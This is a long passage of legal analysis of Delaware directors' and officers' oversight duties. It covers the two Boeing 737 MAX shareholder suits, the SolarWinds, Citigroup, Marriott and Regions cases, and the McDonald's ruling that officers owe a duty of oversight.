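On 15 March 2019, five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed David Calhoun, the lead director. Collins proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality, starting with what the company knew about the crashes. He also reminded Calhoun of their time on the board of Medtronic, a medical device maker, where every meeting began with product safety, ahead of finances and "certainly stock price". Zurn took the emails as confirmation that the directors knew Boeing's board should have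 had a similar practice.

Calhoun then gave a series of newspaper interviews with the stated aim of presenting the board as an independent body that had "exercised appropriate oversight". He said the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the plane, then recommended grounding it after the Ethiopian crash. According to the complaint, all of this was false. Zurn reasoned that a director who claims credit for steps the board never took must know that it should have taken them.

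The interviews reflect badly on Calhoun, but they reveal little about his colleagues, and Zurn concluded only that "at least Calhoun" knew. Collins made his proposal after both crashes, when the board's need to discuss safety was obvious, and he wrote in the same email that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic problem with quality. His recollection of Medtronic is stronger evidence, because it shows that two directors had seen a better system before the crashes. But the shareholders needed to implicate a majority of a twelve-member board, and their case against most of those directors still depended on the kind of inference Strine had drawn.

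The directors also disputed the evidence, arguing in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that Zurn had ruled on a partial record, without the complete transcripts of Calhoun's statements.

### The claims against the officers and over Muilenburg's exit

The shareholders also sued Boeing's officers, including its chief engineer and chief compliance officer. These claims failed on demand futility, although many of the warnings had stopped with management. The shareholders had explained why the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue themselves, but not why they could not fairly decide whether to sue the officers. The defendants also argued that officers owed no oversight duty. Zurn did not need to settle that question, but the court ruled in 2023 that officers do owe one.

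The other failed claim concerned Muilenburg's departure. The board voted to remove him in December 2019 but called it a retirement, which let him keep unvested shares worth about $38.6 million. The shareholders alleged that the directors were buying his silence about how little they had known. Zurn found no specific facts to support this. She also saw a legitimate reason for the payment, since a public fight with its departing chief executive could have damaged Boeing further. The business judgment rule protects such decisions even when they are unattractive.

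### The settlement and who paid for it

By 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes and the twenty-month grounding had cost it $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation. In January 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of that was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went into a fund for the crash victims' beneficiaries.

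The directors and shareholders agreed to settle in October 2021, a month after Zurn's ruling, and she approved the terms in February 2022. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) records that insurers, not directors, paid the entire $237.5 million. The settlement was the largest ever for an oversight claim in Delaware, and equaled about 1% of what Boeing said it had lost.

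Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the shareholders, gave several reasons for accepting the settlement. The directors' and officers' insurance totaled $550 million, but $280 million of that also covered Boeing itself, so other lawsuits could use up that portion. Even Muilenburg, the defendant most likely to lose at trial, probably did not have $237.5 million. The insurers would not have funded a deal that also required the directors to pay. The board could have appointed a special litigation committee at any time, and such a committee later ended the AmerisourceBergen suit.

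Friedlander also acknowledged the weakness of his case. The no-system claim had succeeded at the first stage, but to recover Boeing's full losses at trial, the shareholders would have had to prove that a working oversight system would have stopped the company from building or selling the plane with the defect. He thought this would be very difficult. He had more confidence in the claim about the months between the crashes, but grounding the fleet in November 2018 would also have been hugely expensive, so the directors' inaction had caused only part of the loss. He told the Delaware Court of Chancery that there was no case law on how to prove damages from a breach of the oversight duty.

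Two of the more than 96,000 shareholders who received notice by post objected to the settlement. One, Walter Ryan, wanted the directors to contribute something of their own to show contrition. Zurn called this wish understandable but pointed out that no court had found the directors liable. She doubted that she could reject an otherwise reasonable settlement because it lacked an apology.

Boeing's board had made its main structural changes before the settlement. It created a temporary committee on airplane safety in April 2019 and a permanent one that August. In September it set up an internal safety organisation, which gave employees' complaints their first route to the directors. The settlement added these terms:

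- The board would appoint another director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and would always have at least three such directors.
- Boeing's bylaws would require different people to serve as chief executive and chair, a separation the company had already made in practice.
- Only independent directors could sit on the safety committee.
- The chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year.
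- An ombudsperson would hear confidential concerns from Boeing employees who carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf.
- Boeing would continue to consider safety when setting executives' pay, and would publish its safety improvements.

The ombudsperson had to stay for five years and the other measures for at least four, so they were all still in force in 2024, when a door plug came off another 737 MAX. That incident led to the second suit, on which Zurn ruled in August 2026.

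### Overseeing software that directors cannot assess

No one could have expected Boeing's outside directors to read the code for MCAS or judge its safety analysis. Ryan's lawyer argued at the settlement hearing that the board therefore needed regular reports from someone who had flown each new plane, or at least its simulator. Zurn asked why better reporting from engineers and pilots in general would not be enough. She said the oversight duty does not require directors to have technical expertise: "we look for reporting." Friedlander thought reporting alone might fail because directors without expertise may not understand the significance of the reports.

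Several of the warnings about the 737 MAX needed no expertise to understand. An engineer had asked what would happen if one sensor failed, and a pilot had described the software "running rampant". In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing airplane. Any director who read these remarks could have seen the need for an explanation, but there was no way for the remarks to reach the board.

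But a safety committee would not necessarily have seen them. If it had asked management in 2016 whether MCAS was dangerous, management would probably have answered with Boeing's own analysis, which rated the danger as almost inconceivable. That analysis assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds, which later proved to be a gross underestimate. A director with experience of aircraft safety might have asked where the four-second figure came from and whether any engineer disagreed with it, but one without that experience would have had little reason to doubt it. If the board had received the analysis through a proper reporting system and honestly believed it, the directors would not have breached their duty, even if the planes had still crashed.

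## SolarWinds: whether the duty covers business and technical risk

Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing were all subject to binding federal safety rules. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software supplier, sued its directors after hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems, but they could point to no such rule. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, though he accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for the company. The remaining question was whether directors can owe damages for failing to monitor a danger that no law requires the company to guard against.

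### The hack and what the board heard

SolarWinds earned all its revenue from software for managing computer networks, which it sold to Fortune 500 companies and US government agencies. Its main product, Orion, needed access to customers' own systems. According to the complaint, Russian hackers got into the environment where SolarWinds built Orion as early as January 2019, and then hid malicious code in its updates. Customers installed the updates as usual, which gave the hackers access to their systems. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020 and said it had affected up to 18,000 customers. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were among them. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

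The shareholders said SolarWinds was careless about security. The password "solarwinds123" was in use from 2017 until at least November 2019, when an outsider warned the company about it. SolarWinds told customers to switch off antivirus scanning and firewall protection to run Orion. In 2017, its global cybersecurity strategist gave executives a presentation on the failings he saw, then resigned, complaining that they had not made the changes he wanted.

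The complaint did not allege that any director knew of the password or the strategist's warnings. In the 26 months between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity. It had left the subject to two committees. The governance committee heard one briefing, in February 2019, at which managers stressed the risk but said that SolarWinds had so far been only a "target of opportunity". The committee added cybersecurity to its charter two months later and planned another discussion, which never took place. The shareholders alleged that the audit committee had not discussed the subject. The directors produced minutes of a discussion in April 2020, but the company had left these out of its response to the books-and-records demand, and Glasscock did not rely on them.

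### Why the suit failed

Glasscock began by complaining that oversight suits had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain" since *Marchand*, the Blue Bell case. He then looked for a law that SolarWinds had broken. The shareholders cited 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. The guide was not binding, and the SEC guidance concerned what companies tell investors, not how they protect their systems. He reasoned that, without a legal requirement, how much effort to put into preventing crime is a business decision.

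He also doubted that the shareholders could connect the directors closely enough to the harm, because outside criminals caused it. When a company breaks the law, by contrast, its own people have done something the board might have stopped. He left both issues undecided because the suit failed anyway for lack of bad faith.

The complaint failed as a red-flag claim because the worst warnings had never reached the directors. The February 2019 briefing did reach them, but Glasscock considered it an example of oversight, not a sign of imminent disaster. The complaint failed as a no-system claim because the board had assigned the risk to two functioning committees. Glasscock called the reporting between the committees and the full board "subpar" and said the silence should have concerned a prudent director, but he treated this as carelessness rather than bad faith. Committee members use business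 judgment in choosing what to discuss and what to pass on, and these members were dealing with a new stock market listing and then a pandemic. The complaint also did not explain what they should have told the board or how that could have limited the damage.

This is hard to reconcile with *Marchand* if we compare only the boards' conduct. Blue Bell's directors had heard reports on operations, including a favorable outside audit, and Chief Justice Strine still inferred bad faith because they had no regular process for hearing about food safety. SolarWinds' directors had one briefing in 26 months, given to a committee that told the other directors nothing. Delegation explains some of the difference, since a board that assigns a risk to a working committee has at least made some attempt at oversight. Glasscock also thought the lack of a system is weaker evidence of bad faith when the risk lies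 outside positive law. Directors who ignore a subject that a statute requires their company to address are easier to suspect of doing so knowingly.

Glasscock observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. He did not describe the hypothetical, but one possibility is a software company whose security chief warns the board in writing that nobody is checking updates for tampering, that an attack could end the company, and that a fix would be cheap. The directors believe the warning and agree never to raise the subject again. They have broken no cybersecurity law, but under the Disney ruling they would be acting in bad faith if they had a known duty to act. It is unsettled whether directors have such a duty on cybersecurity, and Glasscock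 assumed they did only for the sake of argument.

The shareholders appealed. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, a short order signed by Valihura (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the reasons Glasscock had given. Glasscock had not decided the main question, so it remains open.

### Citigroup and the problem of hindsight

The distinction between legal and business risk took shape after the 2008 financial crisis. *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009) dealt with the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The shareholders put Citigroup's exposure at $55 billion. The bank had packaged risky debt into securities and promised some buyers that it would take them back at their original value. When borrowers defaulted, it had to absorb the losses, and it wrote down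 $18.1 billion in the last quarter of 2007 alone.

The shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored red flags. Most of these were public, such as a 2005 column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcy of a subprime lender in February 2007, and credit-rating cuts that July. These signs suggested that the market was deteriorating, but they did not reveal wrongdoing inside Citigroup.

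Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, he held that directors must watch for employee misconduct and illegal activity but, unless they act in bad faith, are not personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. He thought it almost impossible for a court to tell in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a risk properly. A bank that lends to riskier borrowers expects some defaults, and its losses do not show that the lending was unwise at the time. If shareholders could treat every business loss as a failure of monitoring, the business judgment rule would protect directors very little.

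Like Allen in *Caremark*, Chandler worried that the threat of personal liability could discourage directors from taking worthwhile risks. He acknowledged, in a closing passage that Compliance Week reprinted, that this view may leave shareholders with no way to hold directors liable when the company loses money. According to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009), the shareholders' only surviving claim was that a $68 million package for the departing chief executive, Charles Prince, wasted company money.

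The hindsight argument is strongest when a board knows about a risk and chooses to take it. Citigroup's board had an audit and risk committee, and the dispute was largely about how directors should have interpreted public warning signs. The argument is weaker when a board has no way of learning about a risk, because that board never weighed it.

### Marriott: can a victim have broken the law?

Before SolarWinds, the Delaware courts heard a cybersecurity suit over the theft of hotel guests' data, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (Will, 2021). The breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests. It began in 2014 in the reservation database of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought two years later for $13 billion. Marriott's directors had ranked cybersecurity as the company's greatest risk for 2016, but they ordered no specific check of Starwood's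 security before the purchase. The shareholder sued too late over this failure, which was perhaps the directors' worst.

After Marriott bought Starwood, managers and auditors regularly briefed the board and its audit committee. In February 2017 the directors learned that Starwood did not routinely replace sensitive data with stand-in codes and that it did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standards. Management planned to move Starwood onto Marriott's own systems by September 2019. Marriott discovered the intrusion a year before that deadline.

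Vice Chancellor Will called cybersecurity a "central compliance risk" that deserves the attention of boards in every sector, but she dismissed the suit. The card industry's standards were not law, and Marriott began to address the weaknesses once the directors heard about them. Hogan Lovells' *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson* quotes her calling this a "flawed effort", which is not a deliberate failure to act. She also noted that Marriott was the victim of an illegal act, not its perpetrator.

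Glasscock repeated this last point in SolarWinds, but a company can be the victim of a crime and break the law in the same episode. After Marriott's breach, the UK's data protection regulator fined the company £18.4 million, according to CTech's *Delaware Court in Marriott ruling*. A federal court in Maryland also let customers pursue claims that Marriott had broken state law by waiting more than two months to tell them. Will's better answer to the notification claim was that the shareholder had not alleged facts showing bad faith.

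### Testing the line on food, aircraft and software

A judge who enforces a statute applies a standard that existed before the disaster. Directors have no discretion to break the law, even if they think the benefits outweigh the penalties, so the judge is not second-guessing a business decision. Security, by contrast, is a matter of degree. A company could always spend more on it by spending less on something else, and after a hack every precaution it rejected looks worth the money. This is a good reason not to let judges decide how much risk a company should have taken.

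The danger of hindsight is a weaker reason to reject a claim that directors had no reporting system, because a judge can decide whether they had arranged to hear about security without deciding how much they should have spent on it. The *Stone* standard refers to "risks or problems requiring their attention", without limiting these to legal ones. A technical failure can also ruin a company and its shareholders even if the company has broken no rule. But hindsight is still a problem when the judge has to decide which risks needed a system, since a company may have dozens that could ruin it, including a rival's better product.

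The line between legal and business risk makes little practical difference for food safety, because the law already forbids the sale of contaminated food. But Strine's reasoning did not depend entirely on that law, since he would not have treated Blue Bell's compliance with the regulations as oversight by its board. Without food-safety laws, the same people would have died and the directors would have known just as little, but a strict rule against liability for business risk would have ended the suit.

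Aircraft are a harder case. Glasscock described Boeing as a failure to monitor compliance with airplane safety regulations. Zurn's holding was broader: she faulted the directors for failing to monitor safety itself and would not accept the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX as a substitute. If Boeing had told the FAA everything and the agency had still approved the design, the board's oversight would have been no better, but under Glasscock's description the danger could have counted as a business risk.

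The case for judicial caution is strongest for software. SolarWinds used its procedure for security incidents 94 times in 2018, and a judge would struggle to say which of those incidents should have reached the directors. But a judge needs no technical knowledge to see that a software company's full board did not discuss security for 26 months. A court could hold directors liable for consciously refusing to set up any reporting on such a risk, while leaving the quality of the reporting to them. That would be a modest extension of the law, and it might not have changed the result in SolarWinds, where the board did have committees.

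New legislation can also bring a risk within the oversight duty. ACC Docket raises the possibility that the SEC's newer cybersecurity disclosure rules will expand the duty. Glasscock's treatment of the earlier guidance suggests that the new rules may have little effect, because a duty to disclose weak security does not make weak security illegal. A statute requiring particular safeguards would have a greater effect, and the same is true of AI safety statutes. Until lawmakers act, directors face the least legal pressure over technologies too new to be regulated. But Zurn left some room for claims over unregulated dangers in her August 2026 Boeing ruling, where she considered whether reports had warned the board of ongoing violations of law "or a risk of serious corporate trauma".

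Even a violation of law is not always enough to support a claim. ACC Docket cites a 2021 case in which FedEx had shipped illegal cigarettes. The cigarettes were "an infinitesimal fraction" of its yearly business, and the court did not consider the risk mission critical.

### Breaking the law for profit

A law-breaking claim alleges that directors knowingly had their company break the law for profit. Lawyers call this a Massey claim, after a 2011 Chancery ruling concerning mine safety at the coal producer Massey Energy. It would cover the directors of Harwick, the hypothetical elevator company, if they had skipped brake inspections after calculating that the fines would cost less than the inspections. It would not matter how well they had monitored the brakes or whether their calculation was right. Delaware's corporation statute does not allow a charter to excuse a knowing violation of law.

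Directors rarely admit to such a decision, so shareholders usually have to prove it by inference. The evidence was unusually good in *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025), which concerned Regions, an Alabama bank. From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions charged overdraft fees to customers who had enough money when they made a purchase. Suppose a customer with $100 in her account made a $60 purchase, and the bank authorised the payment. Regions delayed processing some types of transaction, so a $70 bill might go through first. When the bank then processed the $60 payment, she had only $30 left and owed a fee.

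The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Regions knew the fees were illegal but kept charging them while it looked for replacement revenue. In 2022 the bank agreed to pay $191 million, of which about $141 million went to customers. A shareholder sued to recover the money from the directors under both the Massey and Caremark theories.

Regions had committees that reviewed the subject, and Chancellor McCormick said there was "no straight-faced argument" that the bank lacked a reporting system. She focused on a warning from Jeffrey Lee, its former deputy general counsel. In November 2019 the audit committee received his draft legal complaint, which said that Regions had fired him for objecting to the fees and that executives were postponing a change until they could make up the lost revenue. The board hired a law firm to investigate and heard in December that the new system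 would take another 14 to 18 months. The fees continued until July 2021.

The directors argued that they had merely acted more slowly than the shareholder wanted. McCormick answered that people often delay on purpose, and that a judge may infer bad faith if a board knowingly puts off ending an illegal practice. Nor was she persuaded by the fact that the directors had hired lawyers, whose advice Regions had redacted from the documents it gave the shareholder. If the lawyers advised that the bank could lawfully take its time, the directors may still have a good defence. The directors also pointed out that Lee had a grievance of his own. McCormick thought this argument might eventually succeed, but she could not weigh it before hearing evidence.

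She let the suit proceed as a red-flag claim and did not decide whether the Massey theory also applied. The directors sought an immediate appeal, but a month later she refused to certify it (Reynolds, 2025, *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didn't Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue Face*). On the facts alleged, the two theories are very close. A board that learns of an illegal practice and lets it continue has ignored a red flag, and if it does so to keep the revenue, it has also caused the company to break the law for profit.

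Regions also shows how uncertain the boundary of positive law can be. No agency had issued a formal regulation on these fees, and the Federal Reserve's 2018 bulletin about them was only guidance. SolarWinds' shareholders had also relied on guidance, and lost, but the Federal Reserve's bulletin explained how binding statutes against unfair and deceptive practices applied to overdrafts. Regions could therefore break those statutes even though no regulation mentioned its method. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission Act, also applies outside banking, and the commission that enforces it was among the agencies that investigated Marriott's data breach.

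## Boeing's door plug: what counts as a red flag

A warning had reached Regions' directors through their reporting system. But a large company's board receives bad news at almost every meeting, and not all of it is a red flag. Zurn had to distinguish bad news from red flags in a second suit against Boeing's directors, over a panel that came off a 737 MAX in flight. She dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. The board had spent years reading detailed reports about trouble in Boeing's factories, and the shareholders based their case on those reports.

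### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX lost its left door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit, at 15,000 feet while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely. CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

Four bolts should have held the plug in place. Spirit AeroSystems, which built about 70% of each 737 MAX, had delivered the fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. To repair them, Boeing workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug, and nobody on the job that day had experience of doing so. They replaced the rivets but not the bolts. They then closed the plug without a quality inspection and without recording that they had removed anything. Investigators never located the bolts, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight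 1282*. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates air accidents in the United States.)

The FAA grounded 171 planes, capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and began an audit, which found 97 alleged breaches of FAA requirements. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had violated its 2021 agreement over the 2018 and 2019 crashes. Boeing then negotiated a guilty plea, but a federal court rejected it. Under a replacement deal in May 2025, Boeing had to pay a further $444.5 million to the crash victims' families and beneficiaries. A month later, the NTSB's final report attributed the blowout to "systemic nonconformance issues" in production.

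Three public pension funds, two from Ohio and one from Oklahoma, sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026), published before the ruling, described their theory that a company that reforms after misconduct and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Zurn applied the usual standard, and the reforms made the suit harder to win.

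### What the board had been reading

In 2021 the shareholders showed that Boeing's board had lacked a safety committee and regular discussions of safety. From 2022 the board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received risk registers, which tracked known hazards and the work to reduce them, and reports on incidents involving planes in service. Boeing aimed to tell the directors of any serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks.

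The directors also reacted faster. The board held its first call 25 days after the Lion Air crash, and attendance was optional. After the blowout, the safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week.

The pension funds argued that Boeing's directors had ignored "dozens" of red flags, not that the company lacked a reporting system, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims, Demonstrating the Value of Engaged Board* (2026). They listed three years of routine reports and presentations over 95 pages of their complaint, and said even this list was incomplete.

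### Four conditions for a red flag

Drawing on earlier rulings, Zurn wrote that a red flag must make the need to act so obvious that directors who ignore it can be taken to be knowingly neglecting their duty. To base a claim on one, a shareholder has to show that:

- the warning pointed to law-breaking or a coming corporate trauma, not just to a general risk of doing business;
- the directors actually saw it;
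- the problem it revealed resembles what later went wrong;
- the directors consciously did nothing about it.

The resemblance between the warning and the later failure matters because the suit seeks to recover a loss that the directors' inaction caused. If the warning concerned a different problem, acting on it would probably not have prevented the loss. On the facts alleged in the first suit, the Lion Air crash met every condition for a red flag, because the press had explained its cause, the same software brought down the second plane, and the board chose not to investigate.

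Zurn's mention of corporate trauma leaves room for claims over dangers that involve no illegal conduct. But she also quoted a 2024 ruling about TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, in which the court said the ignored risks "must be legal violations", and she did not reconcile the two.

### Testing the warnings one by one

The directors knew that many of Boeing's workers were new to the job after the pandemic, and that managers thought hiring was harder than it had been in decades. They also knew that Spirit was delivering defective parts, and managers had told them of plans for about twelve repair stations to fix flaws in its fuselages. Both problems contributed to the blowout, since inexperienced workers were repairing Spirit's rivets. But hiring new workers and repairing a supplier's defects are both legal, so Zurn treated both problems as business risks. The board had also responded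 to Spirit's problems in October 2023 by authorising a $100 million investment to strengthen the supplier's finances and operations.

The missing removal records were the possible red flag most closely related to the accident. The FAA requires a manufacturer to record the parts it takes off a plane, and a record might have alerted someone that the bolts were gone. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The pension funds inferred that some of these concerned removals, because Boeing's later plea agreement described numerous FAA actions on that subject since 2019. Zurn answered that nothing showed the directors had known what the notices were about. A careful director would have asked, but a director who fails to ask is only careless unless he or she is deliberately avoiding the answer.

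The pension funds' best argument concerned stamping. Boeing's workers stamp each required step or inspection to certify that it is complete, and some were stamping incorrectly. This was a matter of legal compliance, and the directors were told about it plainly. The 2022 and 2023 reports listed it within a high-priority risk, and the 2023 report added that noncompliance had remained "steady" since 2021 and that management's efforts had not meaningfully reduced it so far. The claim failed because management had been trying to fix the problem. It had investigated the causes, found that much of the trouble came from employees' confusion, and introduced mandatory training and simpler instructions. Zurn saw a continuing risk that managers were working on, and no sign that the directors had to take over.

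The reports of stray debris did not count as a red flag because they did not resemble the problem that caused the blowout. Debris left inside a plane during assembly can damage it, and levels at Boeing had exceeded the company's internal limit. Managers' responses included hiding objects in planes to test whether inspectors found them. For the same reason, Zurn rejected warnings about unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against employees who did certification work for the FAA.

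As with mission-critical risks, whether an earlier problem counts as a red flag depends largely on how broadly one describes the failure. Missing bolts have little to do with stray debris, but both could be signs that factory workers did not follow procedures. The NTSB took something like this broader view when it described faults as "systemic". If courts always took it, though, almost any earlier lapse in a factory would count as a warning of almost any later accident.

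### Yellow flags and repairs that fail

Zurn called many of the reports "yellow flags", a term she took from a 2016 ruling about the bank Capital One. A yellow flag alerts directors to a problem that deserves attention without showing that they must step in themselves. It may concern an ordinary operating risk or a violation that management is already trying to correct. Zurn added that regular reports of general risks may be evidence that the system is working.

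Delaware law presumes that directors choose their response to a warning loyally and in good faith. They do not act in bad faith just because their remedy fails, since a board that backs a useless training programme has still tried to solve the problem.

A remedy can fail many times. Suppose the directors of Harwick, the hypothetical elevator company, learn that mechanics signed off forty brake inspections last year without doing them. The directors order retraining, but mechanics falsely sign off another forty the next year. The directors then buy tracking software, and it happens again the year after. At some point the directors must realise that these measures do not work, and approving another could be a way of appearing to act. Zurn did not say when a board reaches that point, but three years of flat results at Boeing were not enough, at least while managers were still changing their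 approach.

The Regions case had the opposite result, although that bank's board had also responded to its warning by hiring a law firm and hearing about a new system. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues read Zurn's approach as narrower than McCormick's. They note that McCormick was willing to treat several weaker warnings together as a red flag, and to infer bad faith from delay. The main factual difference they identify is that Regions had allegedly delayed on purpose to protect its revenue. A bank can also stop charging a fee, whereas Boeing could not order confused workers to stop making mistakes. It could, however, have built planes more slowly.

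### The production targets

The pension funds alleged that Boeing's board had approved production targets the company could not meet safely or legally, putting profit ahead of compliance. This was a law-breaking claim like the one in Massey, and Zurn thought they pressed it "half-heartedly". They did not allege that the targets themselves were illegal. In Massey, the chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws and chosen to endanger miners to save money. The pension funds had no comparable evidence about Boeing's directors, and asked Zurn to infer bad faith because the board had kept the targets despite the risks in its reports. She held that setting production targets is a business decision.

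The company's documents also suggested that managers moved the targets when problems arose. In April 2022 managers forecast that 737 MAX production would reach 38 planes a month by the end of the year. In December they rated staffing, quality, supplies and the condition of the factories as yellow or red risks, and moved the date to mid-2023. In April 2023 they told the board that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk".

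This evidence helps the directors less than Zurn suggested. A company may postpone a target out of concern for safety, or because it has fallen behind and has no choice, and the complaint described Boeing's "inability to keep its proposed production schedule". *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* says the board agreed to slow production for quality and safety, but in the December example, management moved the date. Still, the pension funds had to show that the directors knew the targets would lead Boeing to break the law, and an overambitious schedule does not show that.

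### Can a board hide behind its reports?

Boeing's directors received a lot of information, and workers still sent out a plane without its door plug bolts. Much of that information came from the company's safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing hazards. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that this system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not proactively identify and mitigate risks. CBS News quoted the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA. On this view, a board can protect itself by sitting through presentations that change little on the factory floor.

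Zurn answered that the pension funds' theory risked turning the "volume and depth of Boeing's reporting from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She quoted the defendants' line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Her reasoning implies that if every frank report could later support a suit against the directors who read it, managers would write fewer of them and directors would stop asking. A board that heard almost nothing about safety, as Boeing's did in 2018, would then be safer from lawsuits than a well-informed one.

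That is a good reason to reject a complaint that treats nearly every report as a red flag, but a weaker one to dismiss a claim about a single legal violation that reports show continuing year after year. The pension funds might have done better to concentrate on stamping. The ruling could also discourage frank reporting because the claim about removal records failed when the reports did not give the subject of the FAA's notices. A manager who wants to protect the board might decide that vague summaries are safer. Directors who asked for vague reports in order to stay ignorant would be acting in bad faith, but that would be hard for a shareholder to prove.

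Lawyers have mostly drawn lessons about documentation. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues recommend clear committee mandates and records of investigation and follow-up. Their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and the defendants. Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight* goes further, advising boards to get evidence that each corrective action worked. Such evidence would have been useful at Boeing, but the ruling does not require it for good faith.

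### The federal suits and the appeal

The pension funds also argued that they could sue without first asking the board because their federal claims that the directors had misled investors about safety had survived a motion to dismiss. Zurn replied that misdescribing oversight is a different wrong from failing at it, and that the federal judge had not explained her findings about the directors' state of mind. In a separate federal class action, an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that investors could not sue as a group because they had no suitable method for calculating damages across the class, as Stempel (2026) reported in *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*.

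Zurn dismissed the Delaware suit with prejudice, so the pension funds cannot file an improved complaint. In November 2026 they asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suit, according to Corso (2026), in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*. Zurn had already joined the Supreme Court when she ruled, and had returned to the Court of Chancery to finish the case, so the other justices will presumably hear the appeal without her. They owe no deference to her reading of the complaint, and in *Marchand* the court revived an oversight claim that a Chancery judge had dismissed.

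## McDonald's: the oversight duty of officers

Officers usually know far more than directors about what is going wrong in a company. But when Zurn ruled on the first Boeing suit in 2021, no Delaware court had expressly held that officers owed an oversight duty. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) held that they do in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, a case about the company's head of human resources.

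### The complaints about human resources

Stephen Easterbrook became chief executive of McDonald's in 2015 and promoted a close friend, David Fairhurst, to Global Chief People Officer. Fairhurst ran human resources, the department responsible for a safe and respectful workplace. According to the shareholders, the two men encouraged a "party atmosphere" at the Chicago headquarters, where one floor had an open bar. Former managers said that human resources ignored complaints about executives and that some staff feared retaliation for complaining.

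In October 2016, more than a dozen restaurant workers filed sexual harassment complaints with the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, and employees walked out in over thirty cities. Workers filed a second round of complaints in May 2018 and held a one-day strike in ten cities that September.

At a staff party in November 2018, Fairhurst pulled a female employee onto his lap in front of more than thirty colleagues. The board's audit committee heard about this and about an incident in 2016. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy, but Easterbrook proposed that Fairhurst lose half his bonus for the year and sign an agreement about his conduct. The committee agreed. The board fired Fairhurst a year later, apparently after he harassed someone again, and removed Easterbrook at the same meeting over a relationship with an employee.

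### Why officers owe the duty

Fairhurst argued that Delaware courts had applied the oversight duty only to directors. Laster replied that the lack of precedent did not mean officers had no such duty. He explained that precedent was missing because the Delaware statute that makes directors answerable in the state's courts did not cover officers until 2004, and shareholders were slow to start suing officers after that.

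Laster found that Allen's reasons for the duty in *Caremark* applied at least as strongly to officers. Part-time directors depend on officers for information, so officers must try to set up systems that collect it. The federal sentencing guidelines that had influenced Allen also make senior executives responsible for compliance. Laster pointed out that if only directors owed the duty, even a chief compliance officer would not have it. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2009 ruling on officers' duties also supported extending the duty to officers.

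His other main argument came from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Officers are agents who report to the board, and an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know, including red flags. Laster asked readers to imagine an officer telling the board that gathering information and reporting warnings were not part of his job. The directors would soon correct or replace him. But if they discovered his attitude only after a disaster, the company could sue him for failing to do these things only if officers owed a duty of oversight.

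The scope of the duty depends on the officer's job, and a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Other officers must try to set up reporting within their own areas, and must deal with the red flags they find there or report them upward. They can usually leave other areas to their colleagues, although Laster wrote that a "particularly egregious red flag might require an officer to say something". He did not have to decide how egregious the red flag must be, because harassment was clearly Fairhurst's responsibility.

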